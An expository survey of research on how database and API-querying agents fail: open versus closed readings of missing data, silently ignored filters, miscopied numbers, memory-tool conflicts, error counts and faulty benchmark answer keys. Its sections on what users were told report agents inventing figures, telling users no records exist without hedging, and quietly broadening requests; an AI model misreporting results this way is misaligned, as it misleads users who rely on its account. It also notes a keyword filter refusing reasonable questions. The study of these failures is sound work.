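People traditionally read business databases as closed. If the supplier enters every order, and the orders table has none from Acme Inc. in May, then Acme Inc. ordered nothing in May. Knowledge graphs usually need an open reading, in which a missing fact may still be true, because nobody can record everything about the world. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) gives the example of a graph with 500 of Bob Dylan's songs. If the graph has no record of Dylan writing the national anthem of Vanuatu, the proper answer to whether he wrote it is "don't know", even though the idea is absurd.

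Many sources need a mixture of the two. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) describes "partial-closed" readings, in which some parts of a graph count as complete and others don't. For example, a graph might list every Star Wars film but only some of their actors. An agent could then conclude that a Star Wars film missing from the graph doesn't exist, but not that an actor missing from a film's cast list wasn't in it.

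Even an ordinary database is closed only in a limited sense. *Abductive Equivalential Translation and its application to Natural Language Database Interfacing* points out that a database is complete about its own rows, whereas the words in a user's question usually refer to the world outside. An empty result can establish that the orders table has no payment from Acme Ltd this week, but it shows that Acme hasn't paid only if the clerk has entered every payment.

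SQL and SPARQL results don't show this difference, so the agent has to work out which reading applies. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested how well Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5 make this judgment. In one example, the question is whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, and none of the titles shown contains it. If those titles are the complete index of the conference, the answer is "no". If they are the top 20 results of a keyword search, or the complete index of the main track only, the answer is "unknown".

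Without further instructions, the models answered "no" in 37% to 76% of the cases where the right answer was "unknown". Explaining the rule reduced this to between 13% and 45%, but it also made Claude Haiku 4.5 less likely to give a justified "no". The models had most trouble when the type of source was the only hint that a list was incomplete, which they recognised at most 28% of the time with any of the four main prompts. These were fairly small models that read short texts and queried nothing, so the figures may not apply to a strong agent. But agents often see incomplete lists. For example, an agent that doesn't find a name among the first 20 customers in a table has learned very little about the rest of the table.

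### Services that don't report the problem

Many online data services are less strict than a database engine about names they don't recognise. An agent queries these services through an API (application programming interface), using named parameters such as job level or company size. If the service doesn't recognise a parameter, it may fail silently, returning a normal-looking response with no error message.

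In *SilentProbe*, published in September 2026, Li and colleagues show two such failures in one commercial service for finding people. They sent it four requests that differed only in how they wrote the job level and the company size:

| Job level | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

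The service doesn't recognise `vice_president`, and it requires a comma in the size range. When the request had a hyphen, the service ignored the range and returned the same number as it did for a request with no range.

An API's published schema can prevent this by listing the allowed values in a form that software can check. Li and colleagues audited 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions. Only 7.5% of the parameters had such a list, and 15.2% had any rule that software could check, such as a list, a number limit or a format. In 40.1% of the descriptions, at least one rule appeared only in prose. The 40.1% is better evidence of a problem than the 15.2%, because some parameters, such as a person's name, can hold almost any value and don't need a rule.

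They then tested live services with a method that compares three requests: one without the filter, one with a value known to be valid, and one with a variant that a model might plausibly write. Suppose the supplier offered its payment totals through such a service. The request without a filter would return 450, and the request for "Acme Ltd" would return 150. The result for "ACME" would then show how the service had handled it:

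| Result for "ACME" | What the service did |
|---|---|
| 150 | Understood the variant |
| An error message | Rejected it openly |
| Nothing | Accepted it and matched no records |
| 450 | Ignored the filter |
| Another figure, such as 300 | Interpreted it as something else |

The real test compares the number of results and the first five records instead of a total. It can't show whether a filter works if the valid value returns the same results as no filter, as would happen if Acme Ltd were the only customer. For this reason, Li and colleagues excluded 42 of the 135 parameters they tried. Some of those filters may never work, so the test probably underestimates the problem.

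They scored 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors. Excluding requests that the services understood, none failed silently in the 111 cases where software could check the rule, but 44 did in the 61 cases where the rule appeared only in prose.

The 0 out of 111 partly reflects how the researchers reached the services. They sent every request through Monid, a gateway that checks requests against the published schema before passing them on. Monid rejected 110 of the 111, so those requests never reached the vendors. The result shows that software can enforce a machine-readable rule, but not that vendors with better schemas are better at handling bad requests themselves.

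Li and colleagues disclose that they are affiliated with the organisation that runs Monid. They argue that the findings reflect badly on the vendors rather than well on the gateway, but the findings also make the gateway look useful, because it catches nearly every error it can check. The audit of public API descriptions doesn't depend on Monid.

### Eighty-eight failures in 88 attempts

Li and colleagues then gave twelve models ordinary requests, such as finding people who work in human resources, and ran the resulting calls on a real service. They focused on three parameters whose allowed values the schema did not list.

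For two of these parameters, the description listed every accepted value, and the models failed in only 9 of 178 attempts. When asked for people with a "verified" email address, for example, they used the service's term, `valid`, every time. The description of the third parameter, for a person's department, gave only one of the 18 accepted values, "executive", as an example, and the models failed in all 88 attempts. They wrote reasonable terms such as `human_resources`, but the service accepted only `hr`.

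When the researchers listed the department values in the schema, the models failed in none of 89 attempts. Nothing else had changed, so this is strong evidence that the missing list caused the empty results. Some requests may still have found the wrong people, however. The accepted departments printed in the paper include `it`, `product` and `research`, but none that clearly means engineering. A model asked for engineers might therefore choose the closest department, which would avoid an empty result but could return people who aren't engineers.

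All 88 failures involved one parameter of one vendor's service. Two other vendors' services produced no silent empty results in 355 calls. Undocumented values cause trouble mainly when they are also hard to guess. One of these two services didn't document its language codes, but the models already knew standard codes such as `en` and `fr`.

### What the users were told

An empty result does no harm if the agent describes it properly. Li and colleagues let the models continue to a final answer for the user and had another model classify those answers. In 94 runs, the last call returned nothing, although the questions were about groups such as engineers and human resources staff, and the true answers were in the thousands or millions.

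| What happened | Share of the 94 runs |
|---|---|
| The agent told the user that there were none | 41% |
| It did so without any hedge | 28% |
| It invented a figure | 12% |
| It tried another value | 12% |
| It recovered the missing results | 0% |

The rows overlap, and the 28% is part of the 41%. In nine of its ten runs, one model said that no such people existed, sometimes answering just "0". Another claimed that about 120,000 people work in human resources at US companies, a number the service had not returned. When the request used a term that the service accepted, the models didn't claim there were no results, so a general tendency to answer "none" can't explain the 41%.

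Most answers included a hedge, and Li and colleagues accept that their results don't support the claim that agents blindly report false absences. A typical hedged answer gave the count as 0 but added that the service's coverage might be limited or that the filter might need a different value. This is more honest than a bare "0", but it leaves the user with a problem that the agent was better placed to investigate.

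Models looking for information security staff tried "information security", "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", and got no results each time. The accepted value was `it`, the name of a broader department, so the models could have tried many more synonyms for security without finding it. They had no list of accepted values, and they couldn't tell from an empty result whether a guess was close.

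One model searching for engineers removed the department filter and got 42,619,384 results. This showed that the service held many records, but reporting that number as the count of engineers would have been another serious error.

The wording of the question may affect how often agents misreport an empty result. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for specific facts, such as a bank balance, and made every lookup fail. When the tool reported an error, the model never invented an answer or a false excuse. When the tool reported success but returned nothing, the model did so in 8.1% of cases. That is much lower than the rate of false absences in *SilentProbe*. The two tests used different models and scoring, but many *SilentProbe* questions also began with "how many", so an empty result could be mistaken for a count of zero more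 easily than a missing bank balance could be mistaken for an answer.

### Wrong records instead of none

An ignored filter is harder to notice than an empty result because the agent gets real records and a believable number. If the supplier's service ignored the customer filter, the agent would report that Acme Ltd had paid 450, the total for all customers.

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, looked for this fault in 15 public research services. When they misnamed a filter in a plausible way, ten services ignored it and returned the count for everything. Three services also ignored a correctly named filter if its value contained a typo, such as a bad date. The size of the error varied greatly:

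| Service | Correct count | Count with the filter ignored |
|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL | 4,225 | 2,921,148 |
| UniProtKB | 666 | 55,460 |
| iNaturalist | 11,212 | 18,185 |

An expert might be suspicious of the ChEMBL count because it is 691 times too large. The iNaturalist count is less than twice the correct count, so someone who didn't already know the answer would have little reason to doubt it.

To see whether agents would notice, Dip and colleagues gave them documentation for nine of the services with one filter name slightly wrong. Seven open models reported a wrong count 89.8% of the time. With the right documentation, they were correct 92.1% of the time. Given the wrong name, the stronger models GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra were still wrong in 48.9% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Luna in 75.6%. The researchers chose wrong names that the services were known to ignore, so these figures measure how agents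 respond to the fault, not how often they encounter it in practice.

Agents may report a count even after being warned that it is suspect. In a separate test on a simulated catalogue, software warned the seven open models when a count had failed a consistency check. They still reported the count in 64.4% of the runs with a warning. Their stated confidence fell, so they had evidently taken the warning into account.

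*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested six models and found that agents recognised that something was wrong in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the normal format. The agents also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which nothing had gone wrong, so some of the detections in the 58.8% may have been lucky guesses.

The agent can also send a broader filter than the user asked for. Li and colleagues describe a car-sales service whose documentation lists a vehicle's condition as "used or new". The service also accepts `cpo`, for certified pre-owned cars, which are used cars that have passed an inspection. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models sent `used` in all 23 attempts. The service correctly returned used cars, and nothing in its response indicated that the user had wanted something narrower.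 Once the schema listed all the accepted values, the models stopped substituting `used` for `cpo`.

Comparing results with and without the filter can expose an ignored filter but not a weakened request, because the filter for used cars worked as intended. The error is visible only by comparing what the user asked for with what the agent sent. The agent could avoid misleading the user by saying that it searched for all used cars and that some might not be certified.

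## Misreporting a correct result

A result-answer mismatch occurs when an agent writes the right query and gets the right result but tells the user something else. For example, the query for Acme Ltd returns 150, and the agent answers, "Acme Ltd has paid 105."

Swapping two digits is only one form of the error. The table gives five, all in answers about Acme Ltd's payments.

| Form | What the query returned | What the agent tells the user |
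|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 150 | "Acme Ltd has paid 105." |
| Value from the wrong row | Acme Ltd 150, Acme Inc. 300 | "Acme Ltd has paid 300." |
| Unsupported conclusion | 150 | "Acme Ltd has paid 150, so it owes nothing." |
| Omission | O1 100, O2 50 | "Acme Ltd's payments: 100 for O1." |
| Answer from memory | 150 | "Acme Ltd has paid 200." |

The unsupported conclusion is false because Acme Ltd still owes 20 on order O1, and the query didn't retrieve what the supplier had billed. Omissions are harder to judge because a good answer leaves out details the user doesn't need. An omission is an error only when the user will mistake a partial answer for a complete one.

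### Wrong digits in the Chicago crime study

*An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (Rao, Swarnakar and Syed, 2026) describes two agents that often made mistakes when copying numbers from query results. The agents answered questions about 8.6 million crimes recorded in Chicago since 2001. Both used the open model gpt-oss-120b, hosted by Groq, to write the SQL and then to explain the result in plain English. The simple agent ran whatever query the model wrote. The full agent first rejected questions that looked irrelevant, then had the database check each query and gave the model up to two more attempts if the check failed. Each agent ran five times with each of four prompts, for a total of 40 runs on 96 scored questions.

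To measure copying, Rao and colleagues looked at questions whose query returned a single whole number of at least 1,000. Of the 849 answers, 399 (47%) repeated the number exactly. In one case, the query returned 2,158,897 arrests and the answer gave 2,158,806. The difference is only 91, but a user who saw just the answer couldn't tell whether the agent had changed the last digits or the first.

The 47% is not a typical rate, because the fault vanished partway through the experiment:

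| Runs, in the order they took place | Exact copies |
|---|---|
| Simple agent, all 20 runs | 82 of 406 (20%) |
| Full agent, first 7 runs | 28 of 154 (18%) |
| Full agent, last 13 runs | 289 of 289 (100%) |

The researchers hadn't changed their code and suggest that Groq may have changed how it served the model, but they couldn't confirm this. The figures therefore describe one hosted service over a short period and don't show how often language models in general miscopy numbers.

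The fault also distorted another measurement. Claude Haiku 5.5 graded each answer from 1 to 5 against the rows that the agent's own query had returned. The full agent's average rose from 2.7 with the first prompt to about 4 with the last two. Most of the rise came in the middle of five runs with the same prompt, just when the copying errors stopped, so better prompts did not cause most of it.

Both agents were also limited by design, because the model that wrote the answer received only the first ten rows of the result, while correct results had up to 77 rows. Suppose a query listed crime counts for all 23 districts in the database, in no particular order. The model could easily report the highest of the first ten as the highest in the city. Its answer would match the rows it received, but the agent as a whole would have made a grounded error, because its query had fetched the right answer.

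Rao and colleagues argue that a single accuracy score merges four outcomes: whether the query runs, whether it returns the right result, whether the answer describes that result accurately, and whether the agent still performs well once its designers add filters and retries. In their tests with detailed rules in the prompt, 98.5% of the simple agent's queries ran and 92.2% returned the right result, but only 21% of its single-number answers copied the number exactly.

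The full agent repaired every query that failed the database's check, but its keyword filter rejected the same eight reasonable questions in every run, such as "Which year had the highest number of homicide offenses?" With the same detailed prompts, the agent got the right result for only 86.8% of the questions.

### ToolHACE and its five labels

Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, built a large test set of answers that misreport what a tool returned. The set, published in October 2026, labels each answer as correct or as having one of four faults:

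| Label | What the answer does | Acme example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer mismatch | Contradicts the tool's output | "Acme Ltd has paid 105." |
| Overgeneration | Adds something the output doesn't support | "Acme Ltd has paid 150, more than last year." |
| Missing tool | Claims or offers an action that no available tool can perform | "Shall I email them a receipt?" (from an agent with no email tool) |
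| Undergeneration | Omits something the question required | Gives the payment for O1 when asked for both orders |

The labels describe the text of an answer, not its cause. A miscopied 105 and a remembered 200 are both answer mismatches.

Most of the examples are artificial. Ivanov and colleagues started from an existing collection of conversations in which a model uses tools, then used a language model or a program to introduce one fault at a time. To create a contradiction, they often left the answer alone and changed the tool's output. In the Acme case, the answer would still be 150, but the output would give a different number. This method also identifies exactly which words are wrong. The set has 48,741 examples. Ten people checked 500 of them and agreed with 90% to 97% of the labels, depending on the type.

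To find out which faults occur naturally, the researchers had four fairly small open models write answers from unaltered tool outputs. Language models acting as judges found faults in 2,155 of the 9,163 answers the researchers kept, or nearly a quarter. Omissions made up 32.7% of these faults, unsupported additions 29.8% and contradictions 14.2%.

These numbers are rough. The judges saw at most the first 2,500 characters of each tool output, so they could mistake a fact from later in the output for a fabrication. ToolHACE's own definition covers only omissions of information the question required, but the judges were instructed to count any omission as a fault, so a short, sensible answer could count as an error.

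The next test measured how well software could find the wrong words in an answer. Given only instructions, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi 2.6 averaged F1 scores of 66 to 68 out of 100. They did worst on contradictions such as "105", scoring 51 to 56. Models trained on other hallucination datasets averaged 47 at best, so training to check summaries or document-based answers didn't help much here.

A small Qwen model trained on ToolHACE reached about 79. It scored 95 when it only had to name the type of fault, compared with about 65 for the three general models. But its test examples came from the same process as its training examples, so it may do less well on natural mistakes. Artificial faults can contain accidental clues. In an early version of the set, 99% of the "missing tool" examples ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like". The researchers removed this clue and another based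 on answer length, but a detector may have found others.

### When memory and data disagree

Information the model memorised in training can also conflict with what a tool returns. This matters mostly for public facts, since a model is unlikely to have memorised private records such as Acme Ltd's payments.

When a model's memory conflicts with a query result, the model can err by trusting either one. If it trusts its memory over a correct result, its answer doesn't match the result. If it trusts a wrong result over a correct memory, it reports the result accurately, and the original fault lies in the query or the data, but the model has missed a chance to catch it. For example, a model that remembers that James Cameron was born in Canada has good reason to check the faulty *Titanic* query, which returned the United States.

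Measuring both directions requires knowing which source is right. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) looked for questions that models answered differently with and without a tool, but such a difference doesn't show which answer is correct. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, controlled this. They asked small open models 542 factual questions and required each to give its best guess from memory. Then they repeated the questions with a tool result that they had made either right or wrong. The table gives the range for the four models with instruction training:

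| Answer from memory | Tool's result | Right response | How often the models gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Use the tool's result | 86.0–93.1% |
| Right | Wrong | Keep the remembered answer | 6.5–17.1% |

The models mostly repeated whatever the tool returned. Even when both sources were wrong, they repeated the tool's result in 78.4% to 86.0% of cases. A larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters used correct results 96% of the time, but when the tool's result was wrong and its own answer was correct, it kept its own answer only 21% of the time.

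Larger and newer models also rarely ignore a tool's result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 tasks, in fields such as law, medicine and finance, where the tool returned a value that contradicted one the model had probably memorised. Seventeen of the models ignored the returned value in only 0.7% to 5.5% of tasks. The other two, both older Llama 3.1 models, ignored it in 11.2% of tasks for the larger model and 30.4% for the smaller. Memory may not explain all of these cases. Soni cautions that the test can't show where a wrong value came from, and an answer that left out the tool's value could also count as ignoring it.

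The models much more often failed to make any valid tool call, which happened in 12% to 29% of tasks. If a model then gives a false answer from memory, that answer is a fabrication.

Models replace a correct remembered answer with a wrong tool result far more often. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with a web search, a second model that summarised documents, and a tool for running code, and secretly altered what each tool returned. On questions that a model could answer correctly without tools, the models adopted the false content in 56.4% of cases with web search, 26.8% with the summaries and 33.5% with code. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they had no tools, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered search results.

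In a smaller test of 90 questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 abandoned correct answers in 33% to 40% of cases.

The 14 models were much more likely to abandon a correct answer when the altered search results were plausible. When the results contained an unrelated value, such as "11" as the name of Germany's chancellor, the models abandoned a correct answer only 6.6% of the time. This is a problem for database agents because their wrong results are often plausible, such as another customer's real total.

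Both experiments planted the false results, and ordinary tool errors may be less persuasive. In *ToolGate* (2026), a study of an agent that interprets images, a wrong tool output turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). But *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* reports that direct access to tools lowered one small model's score on difficult science questions from 44.9% to 39.9%, and attributes the drop to retrieved material that overrode correct knowledge.

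A model may work out the right answer and then report the wrong one. In the code tests by Yang and colleagues, two Qwen models wrote out their reasoning before answering. When they reported the altered number, their reasoning had mentioned the correct one 64% of the time for one model and 73% for the other.

Models may give a number extra weight because it comes from a tool. Six of the models adopted 40.2% of the altered calculations when they had run the code themselves, but 1.8% when the same outputs were in the user's message. The two set-ups differed in other ways, such as whether the model had a tool to call, so the source of the number may not explain the whole gap.

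Users seldom hear about the conflict. In the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers with false content included a warning about it. Varlamov and colleagues had two people read 120 answers that repeated a wrong tool result, and none of the answers mentioned the conflict.

Telling a model to be more sceptical can also make it reject correct tool results. When Varlamov and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to decide which source was more likely to be right, it kept correct memories 32 percentage points more often but used correct tool results 9 points less often. That might be worthwhile for questions about public facts if the tool is often wrong. It makes little sense for questions about the supplier's payments, because the model has no memory of Acme Ltd that could correct the database.

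## Which step causes most errors, and how far the counts can be trusted

An agent can get the Acme question wrong at any of its five steps, and a company that wants to make it more reliable needs to know which to fix first. Four research teams have sorted their systems' failures by type, and in all four counts, choosing the wrong record, table or relation causes fewer than half of the errors. But the shares depend heavily on how each team defined its categories, and some of the answer keys the teams used contain many mistakes.

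### Four counts of errors

Ma and colleagues sorted 196 failures on the Data Agent Benchmark, taking one wrong attempt per question from each of their three agents. Two of the researchers defined the categories after reading 30 failures on the book-review questions, and GPT-5 then applied them to the 196. It labelled 57% as faulty implementation, meaning that the agent had the right plan and data but carried out the plan incorrectly. In 31% the plan was wrong, in 11% the agent used the wrong data, and in 1% it gave up without trying.

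In *Which bird does not have wings*, Shim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied a system that writes queries for Freebase, Google's large, now-closed public knowledge graph. The system ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, so its failures are mainly of historical interest. On the GrailQA test set, 54% of its errors were queries with the wrong structure, 26% involved the wrong entity and 20% the wrong relation or class.

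*ProSPy* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divided the work on large company-style databases into stages in which a model chooses the tables and columns, fetches the data with SQL and then analyses it in Python. DeepSeek V3.2 got about 59% of the questions wrong. Its largest source of failures was the fetching stage, at 27.6% of all questions, or roughly 47% of its errors. Claude Opus 4.5 got about 40% wrong, and its largest source was the Python stage, at 21.4% of all questions, or roughly 54% of its errors.

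Terrenzi and Ayvaz (2026), in *Delegate or Pay*, read a random sample of 50 wrong answers from an agent that explores Freebase step by step. The questions came from ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), a dataset in which most questions take several steps to answer. Terrenzi and Ayvaz held the agent responsible for only 24 of the 50.

| Study | Model | Data | Method | Main causes, as shares of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
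| Ma and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Questions that span several databases | GPT-5 labelled 196 failures | Implementation 57%, plan 31%, wrong data 11% |
| Shim and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | GrailQA (graph) | Researchers classified the errors | Query structure 54%, entity 26%, relation or class 20% |
| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 | Spider 2.0 (databases) | Errors sorted by stage | Fetching data 47% |
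| Yang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Spider 2.0 (databases) | Errors sorted by stage | Python analysis 54% |
| Terrenzi and Ayvaz | GLM-5.3-Flash | CWQ (graph) | Researchers read 50 answers and blamed the agent for 24 | Tool errors, loops or exhausted budget 33%; wrong relation or path 25%; stopped early or ignored a condition 25% |

### Why the shares don't compare

The categories overlap. Shim and colleagues would probably classify the query that counts one of Acme Ltd's orders twice and returns 250 as a structural error, while Ma and colleagues could classify it as a planning or implementation error.

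The researchers' definitions don't clearly separate planning errors from implementation errors. When asked for the decade with the best-rated books, one agent averaged each book's average rating instead of averaging all the individual ratings. The researchers call this a wrong plan, but their instructions to GPT-5 list a very similar mistake, dividing by the number of items instead of the number of records, under implementation. When GPT-5.4 labelled the same failures as GPT-5, it put 44% under implementation and 42% under planning. One of the researchers also labelled 30 failures by hand and fully agreed with GPT-5 on 20. The split between planning and implementation is therefore uncertain, but together they make up nearly nine-tenths of the failures whichever model does the labelling.

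The implementation category also includes some linking errors. An agent may realise that bid_123 and bref_123 could refer to the same book, yet fail to convert one format into the other. Under the instructions, this counts as faulty implementation, even though the agent has failed to match two names for the same thing. About 73% of the benchmark's questions require this kind of matching, so the 11% figure for wrong data probably understates how often linking fails.

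To answer 84% of the questions, the agent must also extract facts from free text. One agent mislabelled patients because its search pattern for "MALE" matched the end of "FEMALE". Another mistook part of a book's ISBN for its year of publication. An agent that works with clean columns would make fewer mistakes like these.

The counts also depend on what the researchers give the agent. Terrenzi and Ayvaz supplied the correct identifier for the entity each question was about, so their agent could not start from the wrong one. The GPT-3.5 system had to find the entities itself, and about a quarter of its errors came from that step.

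Ma and colleagues gave their agents a description of the schema and hints about problems in the data, which might explain why the agents so rarely used the wrong data. But when the researchers removed both, accuracy fell by only two to five percentage points, because the agents looked up more of the schema themselves. The researchers didn't sort the errors from that test, so the agents may have used the wrong data more often than in the main test. The hints occasionally caused errors. One agent found the right answer, read a hint about faulty identifiers that applied to other questions, and changed its answer to a wrong one.

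An early mistake can lead to a later one. Suppose the user asks how much Acme Ltd still owes, and the agent takes `billed` for the amount paid. It subtracts 170 from 170 and reports that Acme Ltd owes nothing, when it owes 20. One person might blame the choice of column and another the subtraction of a number from itself. Ma and colleagues told GPT-5 to choose a single cause if it could. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that bad data from the SQL stage can mislead the Python stage. Correcting one step at a time, as in the AgentHallu test, would help to show which mistake caused the wrong answer, but none of the four counts was made this way.

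The share of each error type also depends on when researchers count. When Shim and colleagues counted the errors in their system's first drafts, 37% were formatting errors. The system rewrites a draft once if its query returns nothing. In the final count, formatting errors made up 0.07%.

None of the four counts has a category for misreporting a correct result. Ma and colleagues' scoring scripts accept any response that contains the right answer, even if it also contains false statements. "Acme Ltd has paid 150, so it owes nothing" would pass. Such misreporting may still be common. In the Chicago crime study, the simple agent miscopied numbers far more often than it wrote a faulty query.

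### What the counts have in common

Linking causes the smaller share of errors in every count, but the margin varies widely. For the old GPT-3.5 system, wrong entities, relations and classes add up to 46% of the errors, almost as much as wrong query structure. For the three agents on the Data Agent Benchmark, wrong data accounts for 11% to 13% of errors, depending on the judge.

Another way to find the weak step is to take an ability away from the agent and see how much worse it does. Bai, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs as Files*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna a whole graph as plain text files and let it write Python code to search them. The tests came from STaRK, a set of requests for products, research papers and biomedical facts. The table shows how often the agent's first answer was right across 710 of these requests.

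| What the agent could use | First answer right |
|---|---|
| All files, with Python as often as it liked | 75.2% |
| All files, but only one Python program | 69.0% |
| All files, but no Python | 68.3% |
| Python, but no files of relations | 44.2% |

These gaps measure how much each resource helps, not how often each step fails. Still, being able to run a program, look at the result and write another added about six points, which fits the finding that agents often make mistakes in the calculation itself.

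Bai and colleagues also describe an error that began with a tool. An agent with ready-made search tools had to find papers on data quality by researchers at the University of the Balearic Islands. One tool returned only 20 of the university's 66 researchers in the graph, and the agent never found the right paper. In a count by step, this might be counted as an error in the agent's search, even though the tool left out most of the researchers.

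### Do stronger models make different mistakes?

The figures behind the drop in linking errors from 46% to 11% come from different systems, questions and kinds of data. The drop is therefore weak evidence that stronger models stop making linking errors first and fail mainly at planning and calculation, though that seems plausible.

Yang and colleagues' comparison is fairer because both models answered the same questions within the same system. With the stronger model, the largest group of errors did move to a later stage, from fetching data to analysing it. But both stages come after linking, which was a less frequent cause of failure for both models.

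They also combined models, apparently letting Claude Opus 4.5 choose the tables and columns while a weaker model did the rest. These are the scores on Spider 2.0-Snow, the version of the test set for Snowflake databases:

| Weaker model | On its own | With Claude's help | Claude alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.8% | 43.5% | 60.5% |
| GLM-5 | 40.0% | 51.7% | 60.5% |

Better linking closed more than half the gap for GLM-5 but only about a seventh of it for DeepSeek. The two models scored almost the same but had quite different weaknesses, so a model's overall score isn't enough to tell where it goes wrong.

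Terrenzi and Ayvaz provide better support for the claim. Their agent uses one model, the planner, to plan the search and another, the chooser, to choose relations and check rows. They varied the size of each. On WebQSP, a set of fairly short Freebase questions, the score rose from 77.8% with a 0.6-billion-parameter chooser to 88.7% with a 4-billion-parameter one. A 27-billion-parameter chooser added only one more point. The planner had to be larger. With the 4-billion-parameter chooser, the agent scored 70.0% when its planner had 2 billion parameters, 84.6% with 9 billion and 87.1% with 27 billion. Planners with hundreds of billions of parameters did little better.

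Small models can therefore already choose relations well, but planning a search takes a larger model. This doesn't show whether entity linking needs a larger model, since the agent was given its starting entities.

Linking may also become difficult again when a database is large enough. *ESQ-Bench* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) has 550 questions about made-up company databases of three sizes, all for Oracle's database software. The largest databases use several names for a customer, such as CUSTOMER, PARTY and CLIENT. The table gives the share of correct results among the queries that ran.

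| Tables per database | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.8% | 87.4% |
| About 50 | 60.3% | 74.9% |
| About 170 | 57.2% | 68.7% |

Claude scored higher at every size, but its score also fell as the databases grew. The questions about large databases were harder in other ways too, so the drop can't all be due to linking.

An earlier trial with 142 questions had found the opposite, with GPT-4o's score rising from 75.6% on the small databases to 95.8% on the largest. Counting only the queries that run can also mislead. On the largest databases, GPT-4o scored 77.8% without help with the schema but 57.2% with it. Mishra and colleagues explain that fewer of its queries ran without help, and those that did were probably the easier ones.

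### Mistakes in the answer keys

Researchers can only count errors if they know the right answers. In database tests, the answer that a benchmark treats as correct, called the gold answer, usually comes from a query written by a person. If that query is faulty, researchers may count an agent's correct answer as an error.

In January 2026, Jin, Zhu and two colleagues published an audit of two widely used test sets. They found faults in 263 of the 498 examples in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public queries (62.8%). An AI agent first tested each query against the database and wrote a report. Two of the researchers checked every example the agent had flagged, and all four discussed any disagreements. The researchers confirmed the agent's findings in 83% of the flagged BIRD examples and 89% of the flagged Spider ones. They also looked for similar faults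 in other examples and, for BIRD, added faults found in an earlier audit.

The researchers define faults broadly enough to include questions with more than one reasonable reading. The earlier audit of BIRD Mini-Dev found faults in only 32.3% of the examples. But the researchers didn't check every example the agent passed as correct, so they may also have missed some faults.

One of the faulty BIRD questions asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. The human-written query sorts the schools by `Enrollment (K-12)`, and the question's hint says that grades 1 through 12 "means K-12", although K-12 also includes kindergarten. This is the same kind of mistake as using `billed` for payments. An agent would get the point by trusting the hint and could lose it by noticing the difference.

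A Spider question asks for the weather within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, which is in the Persian Gulf. The query contains `ST_POINT(26.75, 51.5)`, but Snowflake takes the longitude first, so the query searches for weather in north-western Ukraine.

The human experts made many of the same kinds of error as agents. The table shows how often each kind occurred among the faulty examples. An example can have several faults.

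| Fault | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstands the data or schema | 58% | 58% |
| Query doesn't do what the question asks | 29% | 49% |
| Ambiguous question or output format | 30% | 24% |
| Wrong background knowledge | 11% | 12% |

Misunderstanding the data is the most common fault in Jin and Zhu's study, while agents on Ma and colleagues' Data Agent Benchmark rarely chose the wrong data. Part of this difference comes from how the errors are classified, because Jin and Zhu's category also covers double counting after a join, which Ma and colleagues would class as a planning or implementation error.

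### What happened when the answers were corrected

Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions, 48 of which needed changes, and retested 16 systems. One, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. CHESS's answers to 26 questions were wrong under the old key and right under the new one. For 12 of these questions, Jin and Zhu had changed only the gold query, and in 11 of those 12, CHESS's original query matched the corrected one. For the other 14, they had also rewritten the question or hint, so part of the improvement came from clearer questions.

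Faulty reference answers can also make a system look better than it is. Four of the 16 systems lost points after the correction. One, built on a smaller model called CodeS, fell from 56% to 52%. On two questions, it had left out the same `DISTINCT` as the human annotators and got credit for matching their mistake.

The old and new rankings correlated only weakly, at 0.32, where 1 means the same order. With 100 questions, a difference of a few points between systems could be chance, but a rise of 19 points is too large to dismiss as chance.

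Graph benchmarks have similar problems. Terrenzi and Ayvaz read 50 answers that had been marked wrong and found that in 26 cases the gold answer was wrong, the question was ambiguous or the agent's answer was also correct. For a question about Charlie Hunnam's most recent film, the gold answer is *Pacific Rim*, but the agent named *Crimson Peak*, which came out later. Terrenzi and Ayvaz also cite a 2025 audit that found about half of the sampled gold answers in WebQSP and CWQ to be incorrect.

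Their agent scored 81.6% on CWQ. If the sample is typical, about half of the remaining 18.4% weren't agent errors, and a fairer score would be around 91%. But they didn't check the answers marked correct, and the scoring is lenient, since a list counts as correct if it contains at least one gold answer, whatever else is in it.

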